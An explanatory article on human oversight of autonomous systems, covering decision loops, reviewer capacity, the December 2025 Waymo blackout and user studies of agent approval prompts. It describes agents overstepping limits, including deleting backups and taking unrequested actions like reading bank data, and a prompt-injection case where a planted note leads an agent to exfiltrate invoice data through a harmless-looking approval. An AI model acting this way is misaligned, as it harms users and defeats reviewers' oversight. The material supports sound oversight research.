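# Human Oversight Points and Transparency Logs in Autonomous Systems

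## What is a decision loop, and where does a person stand in it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little or no human help while the task is running. Examples include robotaxis and trading programs. A newer kind is the AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no instruction between them. All of these systems repeat a cycle called the decision loop, in which the system observes its surroundings, interprets what it has observed, decides what to do, acts and records the result. A component is any part of the system that decides or acts, whether a person, a program or an AI model.

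Human oversight means that people keep some ability to follow and change what the system does. An oversight point is a place in the loop where a person, called the reviewer, can approve, change or stop what happens next. A guard is an automatic check that can block an action before the system carries it out. The log is the time-ordered record of what the system observed, decided and did, and of who approved it. A monitor is an automatic process that reads such records and raises alerts.

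### The loop at a dark traffic light

When a Waymo robotaxi reaches a junction where the traffic signal has lost power, its software treats the signal as a four-way stop, a common American junction where every driver halts and then goes in turn, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

The loop begins when cameras and other sensors detect a traffic signal with no lamp lit, along with the cars and pedestrians nearby. The software then has to work out whether the power is out, one lamp is broken, or the cameras cannot make out a working lamp against the sun. The difference matters because a driver on the cross street who has a green light will not stop. Once the software has classed the signal as dead, it applies the four-way-stop rule and chooses when to go. The brakes, motor and steering carry out that decision, and the car's computers store the sensor data,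 the classification and the manoeuvre. By then a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb, so the loop repeats many times before the car is across.

This loop has an oversight point. Before the software commits to a decision, it may occasionally "request a confirmation check" from Waymo's remote staff. The company says it introduced these checks out of caution, early in its deployment.

### The same loop in a software agent

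Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a full server. The model receives, as text, a list of the largest folders on the disk. It interprets the list, identifying a folder of old backups that takes up most of the space and looks unused. It decides by writing a command that would delete the folder.

At this point the model has changed nothing, because a language model only produces text. A separate, ordinary program, often called the harness, runs the command on the server. The harness also stores the command, the time and the output, and passes the output back to the model as its next observation.

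The time between when an agent writes a command and when the command runs is a convenient oversight point. The harness can run the command at once, compare it with a list of forbidden commands (a guard), or hold it until the user clicks "approve". A car that has to brake within a fraction of a second can't wait for approval. But the car can often correct a small mistake on the next pass through the loop by slowing down or steering back, while no later pass can restore a folder that the agent has permanently deleted.

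### Where the models of the loop come from

Several fields came to describe decisions as a similar series of steps. Roboticists long described a robot's work as sense, plan, act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as observe, orient, decide, act, now usually shortened to OODA; his "orient" is roughly the step of interpretation. Boyd was interested in tempo, because the side that completes its cycle faster can act before its opponent has made sense of the last move. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase by the mid-1970s but still described the steps as a straight line in 1989, and he needed a sketch of the loop only in the early 1990s, for his last briefing.

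In computing, the best-known version comes from IBM. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed systems that manage themselves according to goals set by an administrator. A program called the autonomic manager monitors a piece of hardware or software, analyses its state, plans a change and executes it, drawing on shared knowledge at every step. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules, and minutes later automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system returns to the old version (what would now be called a rollback), searches the log files for the module at fault and sends a report to a human developer. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automated systems would first collect information, then give advice, and later handle lower-level decisions on their own, leaving people with fewer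 and mostly higher-level decisions.

A fourth tradition, supervisory control, studies the person in the loop and owes most to the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied people who operate undersea vehicles from a distance and introduced the ten "levels of automation". At level one a person does the whole job, and at level ten the computer does it and decides whether to tell anyone. The step from level five to level six is the interesting one for oversight. At level five the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless the person, who is informed in time, stops the action.

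*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which came out of a US National Research Council workshop, gives the standard definition of supervisory control. Human operators set the initial conditions for a computer, watch it and occasionally adjust it, while the computer "itself closes a control loop" through its own sensors and effectors. The volume also calls designers "neophytes" at building systems that a person only nominally directs.

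Sheridan's *Automation* lists a supervisor's tasks as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Only monitoring, diagnosis and intervention have to keep pace with the running machine. People can plan and program beforehand and learn afterwards, so a system can run far too fast for anyone to follow and still be under some human control.

Sense-plan-act and Boyd's four steps have no separate step for recording. The self-managing components that Kephart and Chess describe log their own performance, but mainly so that the system can adapt. Oversight requires a record for people who were not there when the system acted.

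### In, on and over the loop

Engineers, lawyers and soldiers use the terms human "in", "on" and "over" the loop, but not always consistently. The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The examples below are simplified.

| Where the person stands | If the person does nothing | Robotaxi at a dark signal | Agent on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
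| In the loop | The action waits | The car holds until a remote worker confirms | The command does not run until the user approves it |
| On the loop | The action goes ahead, although someone is watching and could stop it | The car crosses while a remote worker watches and can halt it | Commands run while the user watches and can interrupt |
| Over the loop | The action goes ahead, and nobody is expected to look at it singly | Engineers set the four-way-stop rule and review crossings in bulk | An administrator forbids the deletion of backups and reads weekly totals |

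The simplest way to put a person in the loop is to let the AI recommend and the person decide. *Human Oversight in Automated Systems* (Opp, 2026) describes one such design, in which the system gathers information and presents a ranked list of recommendations. The operator has final authority and can follow a recommendation, modify it or override it. This requires more of the person than an approval button does, because they must weigh several options instead of approving a single proposal. It also gives the machine a good deal of influence, because it draws up the list.

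Waiting for a person's answer is usually the safe default for an agent about to delete files, but a robotaxi that waits is stopped in the road. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025, when confirmation requests piled up.

The same robotaxi shows that these labels fit single decisions better than whole systems. A remote worker is in the loop for the one crossing that the software has queried, but for thousands of other crossings people are at most over the loop. Scales that give a system one grade tend to hide this difference. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. The driver has full control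 at level 0, shares control at levels 1 and 2, and supervises at level 3. At levels 4 and 5 the system has full operational control, with distant human monitoring at most. Calvert also reports policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons, and these are closer to the distinction in the table. Under "denied autonomy" a human controls every critical event. Under "supervised autonomy" humans watch at all times and step in when necessary, and under "boxed autonomy" a human confines the system to an operational box.

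In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as military AI moves up a scale of this kind, human judgment shifts from the moment of action into design and policy rather than vanishing. They see less danger in autonomy itself than in people who are formally in charge but have stopped engaging. This is plausible, but the essay presents no measurements to support it.

### Understandable, monitorable, correctable

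Whether a person can do anything useful at their position in the loop also depends on three properties of the system. The system is understandable if someone can find out why it acted as it did, monitorable if someone can notice in time that something is going wrong, and correctable if someone can change the outcome.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. If the agent deletes the backups at 2 a.m. and the log records every command along with the text the model wrote before it, an engineer who reads the log at 9 a.m. can work out what happened, but seven hours too late to stop it. An alarm on the disk would wake the engineer at 2:01, but if the deletion is permanent, the backups are still lost. Another machine might have a good stop button but no useful log. Pressing the button puts it into a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold with little risk until someone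 decides what to do, but nobody learns what went wrong.

Good results don't prove understanding either. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) recounts the case of an image classifier that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did so without fail by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A monitor that counted mistakes would not have detected the problem until the classifier was given a photograph of a husky in snow.

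### Meaningful human control

The concept of meaningful human control connects these properties to responsibility. Campaigners and many governments adopted the phrase in the debate over autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to develop one from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended that process to include machines and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

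The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. The test is counterfactual and is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system tracks whether there is a pedestrian on the crossing if it would register one who was there and would not register one if the crossing were clear. Its behaviour must also track human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The husky classifier fails the factual half of this test because it was right about every picture it was given but would have been wrong about a slightly different one. The system does not have to be perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on the purpose.

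The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may be those of designers or legislators, and a system can in principle satisfy the condition with no operator watching it. It can also satisfy the condition and serve bad ends, since being under human control doesn't make a system good. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons, which matters a good deal for agents. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to the action, such as the intention to send this draft now, while distal reasons are broader and further removed from it. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. The agent on the server freed up space, which was exactly what its user wanted at that moment, but it destroyed backups that the user's company wanted in the long run.

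The second condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. The classic example is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to a pilot in a highly automated cockpit, who ought to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency. If the pilot could have checked and did not, responsibility traces back to that omission. If the pilot was not at fault, it may trace back to engineers, inspectors or designers.

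Seating someone in front of a screen is not enough to meet either condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example from Horowitz and Scharre, a person whose whole task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". That person is in the loop by any definition. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong, can reduce a more demanding job to the same reflex. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that the presence of supervisors does not guarantee that they are effective when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond theirs.

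The theory is still hard to apply. Calvert argues that it gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems, and researchers have only begun to work out how to measure meaningful human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for instance, combines drivers' own reports with measures of their behaviour in partially automated cars. It is easier to establish whether someone noticed a fault in time, or managed to undo it, than whether a machine tracked the right moral reasons.

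Tracing in particular depends on records. People often use "transparency log" loosely, for any log that an organisation keeps so that others can hold it to account. In the strict sense, a transparency log can only be added to, and it has cryptographic proofs that let outsiders detect later changes. A company can keep a full and careful log of the loose kind and still rewrite entries before an investigation. The "auditable decision logs" that Annett and Giordano want for military AI are logs in the loose sense, since their essay does not discuss how an auditor would detect an altered entry.

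## How many decisions can people review?

An oversight point only works if someone is free when the request arrives. As in a call centre, requests arrive at some rate, each takes some time to handle, and a limited number of people handle them. In an invented example, a company runs 200 software agents, each agent asks for approval six times an hour, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read and answer a request. The agents produce 1,200 requests an hour, which take 6.7 hours to review. Six reviewers would fall further behind all day. Seven could just keep up, but they would be busy 95% of the time, and the agents would sometimes wait a long while for an answer. Ten reviewers would be busy 67% of the time.

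### Fan-out

Roboticists approached the same problem by asking how many robots one person can run at once, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back up to standard. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because most of it is thought, which is hard to time.) Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

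fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot the person is attending to while the others run. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can run 9/1 + 1 = 10 of them. If an agent stops for approval after every 30 seconds of work and each approval takes 15 seconds, the fan-out is 30/15 + 1 = 3.

A high neglect time is not always good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot that stops at every obstacle will have a longer neglect time if it drives more slowly, though it gets no more done. The measure also depends on the person, since someone who distrusts a robot steps in sooner.

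The formula assumes that no robot ever has to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robot in the example waits two minutes on average before anyone attends to it, fan-out drops from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. A robot may wait because the person is busy with another robot, or because the person is free but has not noticed that it needs help.

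Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation to measure how long drones wait for a person's attention. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones on a bombing mission, in one session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with thirteen. Each person used one of four displays, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. On average, drones waited 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because nobody had noticed them. In the busier session, including these waits in the formula for fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, cut the prediction by 36% for the veto system and by up to 67% for the other displays. People whose display recommended ways to avoid future busy periods became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked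 drones in trouble.

Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, and Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. Later work suggests that even this limit is too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can handle. It attributes this to neglect time, which conflates how long a robot can actually manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots the person can run.

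### Why queues grow sharply near full use

A robotaxi that sends a request for help doesn't have to wait for someone to notice that it is in difficulty, but it can still wait in the queue for a reviewer. The length of that wait depends mainly on the share of time that reviewers are busy, usually written *u*.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random and independently of each other, and handling times that vary randomly around an average. The mean wait before the reviewer starts on a request is then

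mean wait = u / (1 − u) × average handling time

A new request waits for every request ahead of it, so the mean wait is the average number of requests already in the system times the handling time. That average number is the arrival rate times the total time each request spends in the system (its wait plus its handling time). The arrival rate times the handling time is *u*, so the wait equals *u* × (wait + handling time). Solving for the wait gives the formula.

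| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait, in handling times | Mean wait if handling takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 2.3 | 70 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | about 50 minutes |

Waits rise sharply as reviewers get busier because a reviewer cannot save up idle time for later. Someone who is busy 90% of the time has six spare minutes in an hour, so if a chance cluster of requests puts them five minutes behind, they need about 50 minutes to catch up, and another cluster may well arrive before then. At 100% or above, the average wait never stabilizes, and the queue lengthens for as long as the overload lasts. Another reason to leave slack is its effect on performance. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

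Sharing one queue among many reviewers greatly shortens the wait. If 70 people share a queue, are each busy 90% of the time and take 30 seconds per request, the corresponding model gives a mean wait of a little over one second, because all 70 are rarely busy at once for long. Waymo organises its remote staff this way. According to its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), an assistant answers one car and then returns to a general pool, and advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a request.

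These calculations assume that requests arrive independently. A large pool can handle the normal variation in requests when thousands of cars meet unrelated problems. It is much less able to handle a single event that makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, by Waymo's count.

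At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. As the remote staff fell behind, some of the waiting cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo had already begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. Service resumed in most areas the next day.

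Accounts of the scale differ, partly because of one misread number. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar figure. But Waymo counted 1,593 *stops* of two minutes or more in its filing, and only 829 of its cars were in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo adds that traffic jams and other drivers, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stops. However, the count leaves out shorter stops.

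More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two more cases.

According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. The hotline therefore failed while the system the cars use to reach a person was also overloaded. Under a state law passed in 2024, such hotlines must connect first responders to a human operator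 within 30 seconds, starting 1 July 2026.

### A cautious rule and a burst of requests

A burst of requests can overwhelm even a large pool of people. Suppose cars send 1,500 requests at once, and each takes 30 seconds to handle. 70 people would need about 11 minutes to get through those 750 minutes of work. The average wait would be more than five minutes, and the longest nearly eleven. If the same requests came evenly over eleven hours, they would take up little more than one person's time.

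At 30 seconds per request, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute, and above that rate the queue grows. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and 70 is Waymo's staffing in February 2026, two months after the power cut. The company has not published how many confirmation requests it received that evening or how long its staff took to answer them. The calculation also leaves out that requests arrived over an hour or more, that the same staff were serving other cities, and that a car that got an answer could soon reach another dark signal and send another request.

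Stopped cars can make the queue worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order in which requests are answered then matters, because a car in the middle of the line can't move until the one in front does. Smith speculated that poor sorting and assignment of requests could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He has seen this weakness elsewhere in the industry.

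Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems about half right, because Waymo's managers lacked an early alarm for such a surge, but the rule that made the cars stop and request checks was part of the cars' design. Waymo said the checks had worked in smaller outages and that it was now refining them to match its current scale.

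The rule was sensible for a small fleet. If 50 cars send requests at once and ten people answer them, the last car waits two and a half minutes. Each car was as cautious in December as before, but there were far more of them, and the power cut made them send their requests in the same hour. Hundreds of those requests depended on whether the power was out in that part of the city, which one person could have answered once for the whole fleet.

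Waymo's main correction does roughly that. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told city supervisors that in such an outage cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the terms used earlier, people move from in the loop to over the loop, making one decision about a region instead of many about single crossings. This greatly reduces reviewing, but people no longer check the car's judgement at each junction. If power returns street by street, the car has to recognise by itself that a signal is working again.

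Waymo also installed an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, gave its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a triage system for urgent problems. It says it has improved its staffing for major incidents but would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

The robotaxi company Zoox describes a different remedy in its own letter to Markey. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves work to another centre or offers fewer robotaxis to customers. Offering fewer robotaxis reduces the number of requests to staff, which is useful when demand builds up gradually. It helps less with cars that are already in traffic when the lights go out, and these also need a way to stop safely without help.

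Smith notes that if the wireless networks had failed along with the power, the cars could not have received remote assistance, however many people were on duty. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

### Staffing, latency and the missing number

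Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 cars. Roughly half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. They only respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously.

By the fan-out formula, if each request takes 30 seconds and no car waits, one person can serve 43 cars only if each car asks for help no more than once every 21 minutes or so. To keep the assistants below 70% busy, the interval has to be about half an hour. Cars parked at a depot need no help, so those on the road could ask somewhat more often. The February figures may be out of date, because the service has kept growing. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides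 a week in California alone in September 2026, compared with 400,000 across all its cities in February.

Public criticism of remote assistance has often focused on how far assistants are from the cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected companies' figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo reported a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro reported 200. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the assistant and 80 back. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

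Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and it fears that assistants may give advice based on an outdated picture. No comparable limit exists for remote assistance, in which the car's software keeps control of steering and braking. For a car stopped at a dark signal, a quarter of a second matters little compared with a wait of several minutes. Jain told the supervisors that the assistants' location had played no part in the December failure. These times support his claim, although assistants can respond quickly and still be wrong.

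How often cars ask for help matters much more, and none of the seven companies that Markey questioned would say. May Mobility argued that the numbers change quickly and are not comparable between companies. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages do not show how many interactions there were. Waymo called the frequency a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests is not material, because its software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant replies.

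Waymo's second argument has some merit, since a request that the car withdraws may take up little or none of an assistant's time. But the company could instead publish the number of requests its staff answer. It has released such data when pressed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that on 9 January 2026 a Waymo representative cited trade secrets in refusing to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, the company voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops. To calculate how close a review team is to its limit, an outsider needs the number of reviewers, the average handling time and the rate of requests. Waymo has published the number of reviewers but withheld the rate of requests, and it has described handling time only as part of a total of some seconds.

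## How well do people catch errors when asked to approve?

In the calculations above, a request counts as handled once someone answers it. But a reviewer can keep any queue short by approving everything, so a short queue isn't evidence that anyone is catching mistakes.

The AI company Anthropic tested this on its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts, for most subscribers, with "auto mode", in which an AI-based guard reviews each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons.

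### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

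The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

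Running a command only if both auto mode and the person allowed it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone. A second reviewer is most useful when they notice things the first one misses, but the testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps the missed commands were harder for anyone to recognise.

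People also did worse as sessions got longer, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity also considers it a core weakness of approval prompts, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

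Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. Fatigue explains even less of the overall result, since testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

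### What a 97% approval rate means

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex, though it concedes that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of reflexive clicking, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

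Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are quite willing to refuse. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, and users know better than anyone whether it is what they want. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts them with a single command, and they have to work out what it would do.

People sometimes cannot catch an error from the approval prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 105 of which involved user review. In 31 of those, the prompt gave too little information, typically showing a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

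Users may also find it easier to refuse a plan than a command, because they can expect a better plan in return, whereas refusing a command may only hold up the work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

The contrast suggests that people engage more with questions about what they want than with questions about whether a command is safe. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have changed their mind, not because they caught an error. Testing whether users notice dangerous steps would require hiding some in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

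Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands to the operating system), and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the reports involve automatic approval, and some users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only show that the user is tired of being asked.

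### How far to trust the result

Anthropic measured its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Those numbers matter because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

The setting may also have made the testers careless, because they were not working on their own projects and a mistake in a test environment would have had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and developers at work have deadlines. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what people catch in their own work, though these differences can't easily explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

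Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode and an AI model graded the harm. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval does not make people safe, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

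The main limitation is that Anthropic compared auto mode with only one kind of human review, a stream of bare prompts. It did not test reviewers who had better information or fewer requests, but two other experiments from 2026 did.

### Better information

An agent can do something forbidden through steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

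Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
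| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. With either of those displays, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a link across several steps.

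The best display also doubled the median decision time, so a team using it could handle only about half as many requests. Its reviewers would still approve nearly a quarter of the malicious ones.

With the plainest display, these volunteers still refused 45% of malicious requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies used different tasks and people, but much of the gap probably comes from what the reviewers expected. Hossain and colleagues asked people to judge requests, half of which were malicious. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to normal work. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

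### Fewer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for fewer approval requests because each unnecessary one uses up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous actions. In its thought experiment, one guard asks a person to approve five actions and another asks a person to approve hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through, even though most people would call that guard safer.

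The experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, complicates this argument. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

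When asked about an unrequested action, people in the first group approved it 40% of the time, those in the second 46% and those in the third 67%. The first group, which answered the most questions, was the strictest. The third group, the rule-writers, chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, when they usually said yes. Even counting the actions their "never" rules blocked, they stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the first group.

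Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes are too few to test fatigue over a working day. Some of the unrequested actions were also hard to object to. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Still, the result counts against the idea that reducing the number of requests alone makes people examine the remaining ones more closely.

### The ironies of automation

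Psychologists described the reviewer's difficulties long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London, who studied the operators of automated industrial plants, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to people. The operator typically has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

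Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

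If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the person overseeing it cannot verify its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and they may lack the knowledge even for that. Bainbridge called this kind of oversight "an impossible task".

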